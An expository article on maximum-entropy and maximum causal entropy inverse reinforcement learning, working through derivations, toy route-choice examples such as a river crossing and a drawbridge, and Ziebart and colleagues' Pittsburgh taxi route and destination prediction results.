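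However, the list of features determines what counts as noncommittal. Suppose the driver combined the bridge and the back streets on two trips in ten. The maximum-entropy model would still give this combination a probability of 12%, because neither feature records it. Adding a third feature for the combination would make the model match the observed 20%, but it would also change the weight on the bridge from −0.85 to −1.61.

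### Where the exponential comes from

Write μ(y) for the feature totals of route y, P(y) for its probability and μ_E for the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to

maximize −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

subject to Σ P(y) μ(y) = μ_E and Σ P(y) = 1

Lagrange's method multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, called a multiplier, and adds it to the quantity being maximized:

−Σ P(y) ln P(y) + w · (Σ P(y) μ(y) − μ_E) + λ (Σ P(y) − 1)

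There is one multiplier in w for each feature, and λ is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero:

−ln P(y) − 1 + w · μ(y) + λ = 0

Solving for P(y) gives exp(w · μ(y)) times a constant that is the same for every route. Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

P(y) = exp(w · μ(y)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · μ(y))

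The sum Z(w), which physicists call the partition function, runs over every possible route. The result is a Boltzmann distribution over whole routes, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, about 2.7.

The reward weights come out of the derivation as the multipliers that make the totals match, without any assumption that the driver has such weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets them as penalties that enforce the match. Conversely, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, every distribution of this exponential form is the maximum-entropy distribution for its own feature expectations. Someone who doubts Jaynes's principle but thinks that people choose routes by the Boltzmann rule will therefore arrive at the same model.

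For the river driver, w₁ = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and w₂ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Back streets only | −0.41 | 0.667 | 0.28 |
| Bridge only | −0.85 | 0.429 | 0.18 |
| Both | −1.25 | 0.286 | 0.12 |
| Sum | | Z = 2.381 | 1 |

These weights describe a moderate dislike of the bridge and a milder dislike of the back streets, whereas strict optimality allowed only weights of zero. They also depend on the frequencies, which maximum margin planning discards. If the driver crossed the bridge on one trip in ten instead of three in ten, w₁ would be −2.20.

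### Fitting the weights

With more features and routes, no simple formula gives the weights, and a program has to search for them. The search maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrated trips. The average log-probability of a trip is

ℓ(w) = w · μ_E − ln Z(w)

The slope of ln Z with respect to w is Σ P(y) μ(y), the feature totals that the model expects. The slope of ℓ is therefore

μ_E − Σ P(y) μ(y)

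or demonstrated totals minus expected totals. When the two sets of totals agree, the slope is zero. The weights that maximize the likelihood are thus the multipliers from the entropy problem.

The search cannot get stuck on a minor peak of ℓ. The curvature of ln Z is the variance of the features across routes, which is never negative, so all peaks of ℓ are equally high. For the river driver, starting the search from zero weights gives expected totals of (0.5, 0.5) and a slope of (−0.2, −0.1). With a step size of 4, the weights become (−0.8, −0.4) and the expected totals become (0.310, 0.401). One more step gives weights of (−0.840, −0.405), which are very close to the answer.

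Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to the fitted model, because the model matches the demonstrator's totals. As with their mixtures, the guarantee covers only the model's random behaviour. A planner that always takes the best route under the fitted weights may do worse.

Because the demonstrated totals are only estimates, Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire for totals that have to match only within a tolerance. Allowing a tolerance is equivalent to subtracting from the likelihood a penalty proportional to the absolute sizes of the weights. This helps when demonstrators are very regular. For the driver who always takes the bridge and the main street, an exact match would require infinite weights, because the exponential formula gives every route a probability above zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 on each feature, the weights are (2.2, −2.2), and the model predicts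 the bridge on 90% of trips.

### Adding up routes without listing them

The slope depends on an average over every route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Twenty successive two-way choices give 1,048,576 routes. The 2008 algorithm avoids listing them by working through the network twice. Let Z_s be the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from state s to the end of the trip.

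The backward pass starts at the destination:

1. Set Z to 1 at the destination.
2. For each action a that leads from s to s′, compute Z_a = exp(R) × Z_s′, where R is the reward collected on the way. Add the Z_a for all the actions in s to get Z_s.
3. Divide to get the probability of each action: P(a | s) = Z_a / Z_s.

The forward pass then finds how often the model visits each state:

4. Put a probability of 1 on the starting state.
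5. Move this probability forward one step at a time, dividing it among the actions according to P(a | s).
6. Add up the probability that reaches each state over all the steps. Multiply these expected visits by the state's features and sum over states to get the expected totals.

On the river network, Z is 1 at work. On the far bank, before the choice between the main street and the back streets, Z is 1 + 0.667 = 1.667. At home it is (1 + 0.429) × 1.667 = 2.381, which matches the result from listing all four routes. The probability of taking the bridge is 0.429 × 1.667 / 2.381 = 0.3.

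The program saves computation because every route through the far bank has the same possible endings. It adds them up once and uses the sum for both crossings. For twenty two-way choices, the backward pass needs only twenty additions.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm's expected counts are sometimes only approximate, so they calculate the probability of each step directly. They multiply the sum over all ways of reaching the step, the contribution of the step itself, and the sum over all ways of finishing after it, then divide by Z. For the back streets, this gives 1.429 × 0.667 × 1 / 2.381 = 0.4. Trips of different lengths would normally need separate backward passes, but Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by extending the shorter trips with a dummy state that carries no reward. This made their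 program about 10 times faster on a 4 by 4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8 by 8 grid.

Transport researchers had used the same idea for decades. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) traces it to a 1971 traffic model by Dial. It also shows that the 2008 model is equivalent to the recursive logit, which Fosgerau and colleagues developed independently and published in 2013. Because step 2 is linear in Z, the recursive logit solves for all the Z values at once as a system of linear equations, whereas the 2008 algorithm approximates them by repeated passes.

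If the road network contains loops, a driver has infinitely many possible routes, and Z may be infinite. Suppose a junction has three loops leading back to it, each with a reward of −1. Each extra circuit triples the number of routes but multiplies each route's contribution to Z by 0.37, so their combined contribution grows by about 10% per circuit and Z is infinite. With a reward of −2 per loop, the combined contribution shrinks by more than half per circuit and Z is finite. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z is always finite if the model limits trip length or discounts later rewards. Without either, Z can be infinite even when every reward is negative, but not at the best-fitting weights if the demonstrated trips all end.

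### Three routes from A to B

Both the Bayesian methods and Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching also used Boltzmann choice, but they applied it to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 start on the same road and then separate, while Route 3 takes a different road from A.

The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level model compares the two roads out of A by Q*, the value of the best route that continues from each. These values are equal, so each road gets 50%. Routes 1 and 2 share one of the roads and split its 50%, so they get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues add that the action-level percentages change on the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

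The action-level model can make the worst route the most likely. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are each worth 0.2 more than route 3, and the rationality parameter is 1.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Action-level probability | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Route-level probability | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% |

Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias. The term comes from Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, who studied programs that label sequences, such as the words in a sentence, in *Conditional Random Fields*. In their example, a program reads letters one at a time to distinguish "rib" from "rob". Both words begin with r, so the program divides its probability about equally between two branches. Each branch has only one way to continue, so all of its probability must follow that path whatever the next letter is. The middle letter therefore has no effect,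 even though it is the only one that differs between the words. Lafferty and colleagues solved the problem by scoring each whole sequence and normalizing once over all sequences, as the maximum-entropy model does with routes.

The problem is milder in IRL. The letter-reading program has no information about what lies beyond a branch, whereas Q* includes the rewards further along the road, so a terrible road after the junction makes the turn towards it less likely. But Q* counts only the best route beyond the turn, so the number of good routes there doesn't affect it. This makes no difference for the river driver, because both crossings lead to the same two streets, and the two models give identical probabilities.

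The two models can infer different rewards from the same behaviour. If a driver uses the three routes equally often, a route-level learner infers that their rewards are equal. An action-level learner infers that routes 1 and 2 each have a reward ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than route 3, because two thirds of the trips take the road they share. If the driver instead takes route 3 on 50% of trips and routes 1 and 2 on 25% each, the action-level learner infers equal rewards, and the route-level learner infers that route 3's reward is 0.69 higher than that of route 1 or route 2.

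In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues raise two more objections to the action-level model. Its likelihood can have several peaks, so a search for the best weights may stop at the wrong one. The fitted model is also not guaranteed to earn as much reward as the demonstrator. Both are good reasons for an engineer to prefer the route-level model, but they aren't evidence about how people choose.

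### Choosing at each junction

Deciding at each junction does not by itself produce label bias. The 2008 algorithm also generates a route one action at a time. At A it takes the shared road with probability 2/3, then picks route 1 or route 2 with probability 1/2 each, so each of these routes has probability 1/3. The natural argument for action-level models is that a driver may well decide at each junction instead of comparing complete routes at home. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) notes that some later transport models do describe drivers who are short-sighted or who adapt along the way.

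Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, give the general result. Suppose a driver at each junction follows a Boltzmann rule in which the value of carrying on from state s is

V(s) = ln Σ exp( R(s, a) + V(s′) )

where the sum runs over the actions a, and s′ is the state that each leads to. This V(s) is ln Z_s. When the probabilities along a route are multiplied together, the intermediate values cancel, leaving exp(total reward − V(start)), which is the maximum-entropy formula. The cancellation requires certain outcomes and no discounting.

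The two models therefore differ in the value they assume a driver places on a turn. The action-level model uses the value of the best route beyond it. The route-level model adds a bonus for having more routes to choose from, which is ln 2 for two equally good routes. A driver who expects to hear about traffic on the way has a reason to value the extra choice, because one of the two roads may turn out to be clear, but the second road adds nothing for a driver who already knows which one to take.

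The bonus is hardest to defend when the routes are nearly the same. If the map lists the tunnel's two tubes as separate roads, the river driver still takes the bridge on 30% of trips, but the weight on the bridge changes from −0.85 to −0.15 because the model now counts twice as many routes through the tunnel. In the three-route example, if routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a car park they pass, 25% each for those routes and 50% for route 3 is more plausible than three equal shares.

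Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this in an online study where participants chose among routes drawn on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In one group, the good options were one route to the left of the obstacle and a matching one to the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group also saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first and equally long. Route-level Boltzmann choice predicts that the left route's share falls to 23%. The actual share was 41%. Their own model, which reduces the weight of routes with similar features, predicted no change from 47.5%.

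The second group had only 37 people, and picking from a few drawings is different from driving. The result is still clear evidence against giving each near-duplicate route an equal share. It is weaker evidence for action-level models, which discount similar routes only if they begin with the same turn. If the three right-hand routes separated at the first step, the action-level model would also predict 23%.

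Transport researchers call this the overlapping-paths problem. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes the common remedy, which is to correct each route's value according to how much of the route it shares with others. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that overlapping routes also share attributes the modeller has not recorded, so the errors in their values are correlated, and that allowing for this is crucial to accurate prediction. However, it can make the model much slower to fit. On a network of 42,384 links, fitting the recursive logit to cyclists' routes took 1 hour, and fitting a version with correlated errors took 336 hours.

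### What the model means by noise

The maximum-entropy model reproduces the driver's mixture of routes but doesn't explain why the routes vary. Ziebart and colleagues list several possible causes: the driver may know things the learner cannot observe, the learner's information may be inaccurate, or the driver may choose partly at random. The model does not distinguish between these causes and treats any variation that its features and weights don't account for as noise.

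The same formula can describe a traveller who makes no mistakes. Zimmermann and Frejinger interpret the random part of a route's value as factors that the traveller sees but the modeller doesn't. If these factors follow a particular bell-like distribution, independently for each route, the choices of a traveller who always picks the best route follow the Boltzmann probabilities exactly. Tran and colleagues also interpret entropy as a limit on how precisely people choose, or as a device the modeller adds for convenience. They warn that these interpretations lead to different predictions when conditions change.

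The river driver's weight on the bridge is −0.85 whether the three bridge trips were careless or a response to traffic reports about the tunnel. If the city then widened the tunnel so that it never jammed, a driver who had been avoiding jams would stop using the bridge, while a careless driver would use it as often as before. The model would predict the bridge on 30% of trips in both cases, because none of its features records traffic in the tunnel.

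## What had to change when actions have random outcomes?

A driver's choice of route determines where the car goes, but in other settings an action's outcome depends partly on chance. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled this case with an approximation that makes risky actions look too attractive. In 2010, they replaced it with the principle of maximum causal entropy, under which a choice may depend only on what the person has found out so far.

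### The 2008 approximation

Suppose the river driver's bridge is now a drawbridge. The tunnel is always worth 1. The bridge is worth 2 if it is down and 0 if it is up for a ship, and the driver can't see it before committing to it. It is down half the time, so both crossings are worth 1 on average.

The 2008 treatment starts from a complete list of outcomes, o, which specifies the next state for every action. Once o is fixed, no chance remains, so the formula for certain outcomes applies. The probability of a route y is then an average over the lists that are compatible with it:

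P(y) = Σ P(o) exp(w · μ(y)) / Z(w, o)

There are usually far too many lists to add up. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every list. This leaves

P(y) ≈ exp(w · μ(y)) × (the product of the transition probabilities along y) / Z(w)

For the drawbridge, the approximation gives these probabilities:

| Route | Chance of outcome | exp(reward) | Product | Probability |
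|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 39.3% |
| Bridge, down | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 53.4% |
| Bridge, up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 7.2% |

Under the formula, the driver takes the bridge about 61% of the time, although the bridge is no better than the tunnel on average. This is because the formula exponentiates each outcome's reward before averaging, so the good outcome raises the average more than the bad one lowers it. The formula also implies that the bridge is down 88% of the times the driver takes it, but the true figure is 50%. The assumption about Z is far off here, since Z is 3.7 when the bridge is up and 10.1 when it is down.

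The error grows with the size of the rewards. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the bridge's share would be 50.1%, and if they were five times larger, it would be 98.7%. The approximation is reasonable when no single random event changes the reward much, and worst for drivers who choose decisively.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes the fault differently. Under the approximation, the agent in effect chooses the next state, and the logarithm of that state's probability is added to its value as a penalty. Finding the bridge down is then worth 2 + ln 0.5, or 1.31, which is more than the tunnel is worth. If the bridge is worth 10 one day in ten and nothing otherwise, the good day is worth 10 + ln 0.1, or 7.7, and the driver takes the bridge almost every time.

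The original average describes a driver who knows every outcome in advance, so computing it exactly would not solve the problem. Such a driver would take the second bridge nearly always on its good days and 27% of the time on its bad ones.

| Model | Bridge worth 0 or 2, equally likely | Bridge worth 10 one day in ten, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 formula before approximation | 50% | 34% |
| 2008 approximation | 61% | 99.9% |
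| Maximum causal entropy | 50% | 50% |

The exact formula gives the right answer for the first bridge only because the two outcomes happen to be symmetrical.

### Conditioning on what has been revealed

The 2010 paper borrows its central idea from directed information theory, which deals with communication channels that have feedback. Write s₁, s₂, … for the states and a₁, a₂, … for the actions. An ordinary conditional probability of the actions, given the states, lets every action depend on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. The causally conditioned probability uses only the states up to the moment of choice:

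P(actions ‖ states) = Π P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The causal entropy is the expected negative logarithm of this product. It measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who learns the states as they occur.

Maximizing the entropy of whole paths instead would wrongly favor actions just because their results are uncertain. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this entropy is the sum of the causal entropy and the randomness of the environment. If all the rewards were zero, for example, the driver would take the drawbridge two times in three, because that makes the three possible paths equally likely. If only causal entropy were maximized, the driver would take it half the time.

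The new problem is therefore to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature totals, with the transition probabilities fixed at their real values.

### The soft Bellman equations

As before, Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each feature, and the multipliers act as reward weights w. For fixed weights, the policy has to maximize

E[ Σ ( w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ln P(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

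The first term is the reward, and the second is a bonus for unpredictable choices. We can solve this by working backwards from the end of the trip, as with an ordinary MDP.

Let V(s) be the most that the driver can still collect from state s, counting both terms. Taking action a yields its reward, and then chance selects the next state, so

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

With discounting, γ multiplies the sum. In state s, the best action probabilities maximize

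Σ P(a | s) ( Q(s, a) − ln P(a | s) )

subject to adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes Q(s, a) − ln P(a | s) the same for every action. Since the quantity to be maximized is an average of these equal numbers, their common value is V(s). Hence

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

and, because the probabilities add up to 1,

V(s) = ln Σ exp( Q(s, a) )

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equations, which define optimal behaviour, have the largest Q(s, a) in place of the logarithm of the sum.

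This model averages over random outcomes to get Q for each action, then exponentiates Q to get the driver's choice probabilities. For the drawbridge, Q is 1 for the tunnel and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the bridge, so each gets 50%. The 2008 approximation also exponentiates the values of the random outcomes. When every action has one certain outcome, there is nothing to average, so the two models give the same probabilities.

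### Learning the weights

The search for the weights is the same as before, except that the action probabilities now come from the soft Bellman equations. Ziebart and colleagues show that this search converges to the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable.

Luck in the demonstrations can make the totals impossible to match. A driver who finds the drawbridge down on seven of ten crossings collects 1.4 per trip, but no policy can average more than 1. Trying to match 1.4 exactly would push the weight on this reward up without limit. To avoid this, the learner can allow a tolerance, or it can combine the driver's observed choices with the known probabilities of the outcomes, so that each crossing of the drawbridge counts as 1.

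Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case expected log loss over all behaviour that matches the known feature totals. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the action that occurs. At the drawbridge, where the average reward gives no information about the choice, a forecast of 50% for each route has a loss of 0.69 whichever route the driver takes. A forecast of 61% for the bridge has a loss of 0.93 on every trip if the driver always uses the tunnel. The guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities and feature totals are correct, and it doesn't imply that people choose in this way.

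### How the soft value differs from the optimal value

Most Bayesian methods use Boltzmann choice over optimal action values (Q*), which also averages over chance and gives the drawbridge 50%. Q* is calculated as if the driver, who chooses noisily now, will act perfectly from the next step on. The soft value instead allows for noise in later choices too, and equals the expected reward from those choices plus their entropy.

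Suppose one road leads to work with a reward of 0. Another leads to a junction where the correct turn has a reward of 0 and the wrong turn has a reward of −3. Under Q*, the roads are equally good, so a noisy driver takes each 50% of the time. At the junction, the driver takes the wrong turn about 5% of the time, which lowers the expected reward to −0.14. But the entropy of that choice adds 0.19, so the soft value is +0.05 and the driver takes the road with the junction 51% of the time.

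A driver who knew that they sometimes took wrong turns, and disliked the lost reward, would do the opposite. If that driver valued the second road at −0.14, its share would be 46%. The soft value accounts for future noise, but the entropy bonus always outweighs the reward lost to mistakes, because V(s) is never less than the largest Q(s, a). The model therefore can't represent a driver who avoids a tricky junction for fear of making an error there. As the weights grow, the noise and the bonus both shrink relative to the rewards, and the policy approaches the optimal one.

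### Helicopters, pursuers and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 model on three simulated problems. In the first, a helicopter had to hover despite random disturbances. They generated five imperfect flights of 100 time steps by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. From these flights they learned one cost function with their own method and another with maximum margin planning. They then built the optimal controller for each learned cost function and scored it by the true one.

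Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. The controller from the causal model did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. At least matching the demonstrations was guaranteed here because the costs were quadratic and the dynamics linear. In such problems, the best controller is the fitted noisy policy with its noise removed, and removing noise can only lower the cost. Fitted weights don't usually provide this guarantee, and it doesn't extend to drivers choosing among streets.

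The second test was the only one to compare the causal model directly with the 2008 treatment of chance. Three agents moved around a 4 by 4 grid, and each liked or disliked sharing a cell with each of the others. An attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. For each of six settings, the models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth sequence. The causal model consistently predicted better. The simulated agents planned using the real chances of success, which put a model that let them accept a penalty to ignore those chances at a disadvantage. The test did not address the possibility that real people misjudge chances.

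Even in this small game, one evader in some settings helped its pursuer corner a second evader that the pursuer liked better, and so escaped. Each agent's rewards depended on the other agents' policies, and the learner had to infer those policies too. Ziebart and colleagues updated one agent at a time, which may not find the best overall fit.

In the third test, a mechanic doesn't know which part has failed in a car that won't start. The mechanic can test or replace a component, and weighs the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The model conditions each action only on the test results so far. It predicted the mechanic's actions better than a simple model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. The comparison was weak, because the frequency model didn't include the reasons for the actions.

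Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops the theory for decisions, control and multi-player games. In games, the method can require behaviour to be rational in the game-theoretic sense, in addition to or instead of matching feature totals, and otherwise leaves it as uncertain as possible. The thesis evaluates the approach on real data, covering more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving and weeks of people's indoor movements, and on multi-player games with random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model of the taxi data treats the outcome of every turn as certain, so the data modelled that way can't show whether the causal version is better.

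### A second look at the 2008 model

The 2008 formula for random outcomes rested on two convenient assumptions. In 2020 Snoswell and colleagues gave it a proper derivation. They begin with q, the weight that chance alone gives each path, which is the product of its transition probabilities. They then look for the path distribution P that matches the demonstrated totals and otherwise stays as close as possible to q, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

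Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / q(y) )

The solution is exactly the 2008 formula.

Their derivation also shows how the 2008 and 2010 models are related. Snoswell and colleagues let P differ from the real transition probabilities, as when the drawbridge is down on 88% of crossings. If P has to match the real probabilities, they cancel from the fraction and the divergence becomes minus the causal entropy, so minimizing it gives the 2010 model. A 2009 paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, also started from q but arrived at a formula that averages over chance inside the exponential. It prints Z in that average where ln Z seems to be meant. The new derivation is sound, but it doesn't make the 2008 model suitable for a driver who has no influence over the bridge.

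Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithm does not compute the 2008 model's expected feature totals exactly, and the original researchers confirmed this. One reason is that the forward pass combines the model's action probabilities with the real chances of each outcome. In the drawbridge example, this gives the driver an expected reward of 1, while the model's own path probabilities give 1.46. A 2010 revision of the algorithm has the same problem.

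Snoswell and colleagues compared their exact algorithm with both published versions on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery 4 by 4 grid. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations by an optimal agent. They measured error as the value lost by planning with the learned reward, summed over all starting states.

| Algorithm | Error | Log-likelihood of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
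| Published in 2008 | 634.0 | −336 |
| Revised in 2010 | 596.7 | −365 |
| Exact | 55.2 | −133 |

The exact algorithm was clearly better, but its error did not reach zero even with more demonstrations. Snoswell and colleagues traced the remaining error to attempts that failed by chance. Even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and when they removed the failed ones, the error fell to zero. This fits a model that treats outcomes as partly chosen, because an unlucky slip then counts as evidence about what the agent wants. Removing failures worked here, but it requires knowing in advance what counts as success.

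On a large set of Porto taxi trips, the exact algorithm also predicted routes far better than the 2008 algorithm, which did no better than random weights. Random outcomes can't explain that gap, because each turn in the Porto model has only one possible result. The 2008 algorithm had done well on Pittsburgh taxi trips, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how the two groups implemented it.

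### The version in use

The 2022 primer calls maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL and recommends it whenever outcomes are random. The primer also replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can still learn by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. The argument from matching feature totals then no longer applies, but the method seems to work well in practice.

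The older path formula is still used because it is simpler to compute. Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL, two methods that learn neural-network rewards for simulated robots, build on it, and the primer describes it as well suited to environments whose dynamics are unknown but not random. Some recent work combines the two versions. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) defines a demonstrator who maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of each action, which is the causal model. It then writes the probability of a path as the exponential of its reward, multiplied by its transition probabilities, which is the 2008 formula. The two agree when outcomes are certain but can differ when outcomes are random, as they would at a drawbridge.

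## What did these models learn from taxi drivers, and could they tell where a driver was going?

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 maximum-entropy model on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It predicted routes somewhat better than the other IRL methods of the time, but its predicted destinations were often wrong by several kilometres.

### Twelve weeks of taxi trips

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to record 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, collecting data on over 100,000 miles and over 3,000 hours of driving. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on the same data, reports that the drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, with a median of nine years. The GPS devices took a reading only every 6 to 10 seconds, so the researchers used a particle filter to work out which roads a taxi had followed. The filter simulates many cars on the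 map and concentrates on those that best fit the readings.

They then cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stayed nearly still for long enough. Letting out a passenger can take no longer than waiting at a red light, so some recorded trips may join two journeys. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they covered fewer than ten road segments, went in circles or were too noisy. They trained the models on 20% of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Leaving out circular trips was reasonable because a taxi circling in search of a fare has no fixed destination, but the results describe only driving that already looked like travel from one place to another.

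The map was an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and over 900,000 transitions between them as actions. A trip ended when the driver reached the destination, and the same feature weights applied to all destinations. The 22 features measured the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and counted the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left and hard right. No feature recorded the time of day, traffic or weather.

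Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum-entropy model over a fixed class of "reasonably good" routes instead of every route below a certain length. This saved time and excluded most loops. The probability the model assigns to a route is therefore relative to other sensible routes, not every route a driver could have taken.

### How much the learned costs add

The researchers gave each model the start and destination of a trip and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

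| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-level choice, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level choice, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure, but the fastest route already matched most of the distance the drivers covered. The fastest route left 27.6% of the distance unmatched, and the model reduced this to 21.2%, a 23% reduction. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on maximum entropy, because the costs learned by the action-level model gave 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points despite that model's label bias. Switching to maximum entropy added the other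 point and about 165 closely matched trips out of 7,403.

The fastest-route baseline was also crude, because it calculated travel time from the speed of each road and ignored turns. The maximum-entropy model had a penalty for each kind of turn, and it learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes with many short roads. Because turns and junctions take time, part of the improvement may come from a better estimate of travel time rather than from any preference for something other than speed.

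The maximum-entropy model's advantage looks larger when measured by log-probability. If these are natural logarithms, it gave a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that the action-level model gave it. This figure needs some caution because the paper describes the trips behind it as training trips in one place and as withheld trips in another. Also, if the action-level model had to spread its probability over all routes, while the maximum-entropy model spread it only over reasonable ones, that restriction would account for some of the gap.

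### Why drivers leave the fastest route

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz's study of 102 drivers, in which only 35% of the 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a popular commercial route planner.

Ziebart and colleagues also surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. The students looked at four maps with familiar endpoints and chose a route under six conditions, such as the morning rush hour or just after snowfall. For the pair of endpoints they knew best, they chose among seven routes, and no more than eight students picked any one route under any condition. Only six students chose the same route under all six conditions. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes between the same endpoints. In any condition, at most two students chose the route that both Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint recommended.

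The survey was small and the students chose routes on paper, but it is still good evidence that a single "best" route will often be wrong, and that the 22 features left out things that matter to drivers. The taxi drivers rated accidents, construction and the time of day as the strongest influences on their routes.

### Predicting turns and routes

For the second paper, the researchers added versions of the features for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends, along with traffic reports updated every 15 minutes. They also gave every road segment its own weight, to cover whatever the other features missed, and penalized large weights to keep the model from memorizing the training trips. This time they trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20%.

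The first test was to predict drivers' next turns, given their destinations, across 55,725 decisions. The baselines were Markov models, which predict a turn from what drivers did at the same intersection in matching circumstances.

| Model | Correct turns | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Markov model using recent roads | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Markov model using the destination | 85.8% | −0.319 |
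| Maximum entropy without context | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Maximum entropy with context | 93.2% | −0.201 |

The full model made half as many errors as the best Markov model. Knowing the destination helped a Markov model little, because few earlier trips had passed the same intersection on the way to the same place. The Markov model's accuracy was highest when the researchers treated the whole city as one destination, and fell to 59.3% when they divided the map into a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 cells. The maximum-entropy model can use an exact destination that no driver has visited, because it learns which roads drivers prefer and then calculates which turns lead to the destination along those roads.

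On whole routes, the best Markov model matched 62.5% of the distance, the fastest route 72.5% and the maximum-entropy model 82.6%. They matched at least 90% of the distance on 30.1%, 44.0% and 61.0% of trips, respectively. The fastest route scored almost the same as in the first paper, so the two sets of test trips were probably about equally hard. The maximum-entropy model's rise from 78.8% to 82.6% therefore suggests that the extra features, the larger training set or both helped. Ziebart and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with margin planning or action-level choice, which might have improved just as much.

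### From part of a route to its destination

A model that predicts routes from destinations can also work backwards. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B and might be heading for any of several destinations d. Write Z(A→d) for the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from A to d. If d is the destination, the probability that the trip starts with the observed stretch is

exp(reward of the stretch) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d)

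The first factor is the same for every destination, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares them:

P(d | stretch from A to B) ∝ P(d) × Z(B→d) / Z(A→d)

The ratio is large if B lies on a good route from A to d and small if going through B is a detour. The prior P(d) describes how often drivers go to d. The program already computes these sums to fit the weights, so predicting a destination takes little extra computation.

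Suppose our river driver takes the bridge one morning. The driver takes it on 30% of trips to work, and the ratio for work is 1.667 / 2.381 = 0.70. The driver also sometimes visits a hospital at the far end of the bridge, and going there through the tunnel requires a detour with a reward of −2. For the hospital, Z is 1 from the bridge and 0.429 + 0.135 = 0.564 from home, so the ratio is 1.77. If the driver goes to work on 90% of mornings and to the hospital on 10%, taking the bridge raises the probability of the hospital from 10% to 22%, but work is still much more likely because of its higher prior.

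In a similar case from the 2008 papers, a taxi had been heading west, which is an inefficient way to reach any of three destinations in the east of the city. The model ruled these out and divided its probability between the two remaining destinations, mainly according to how often drivers went to each.

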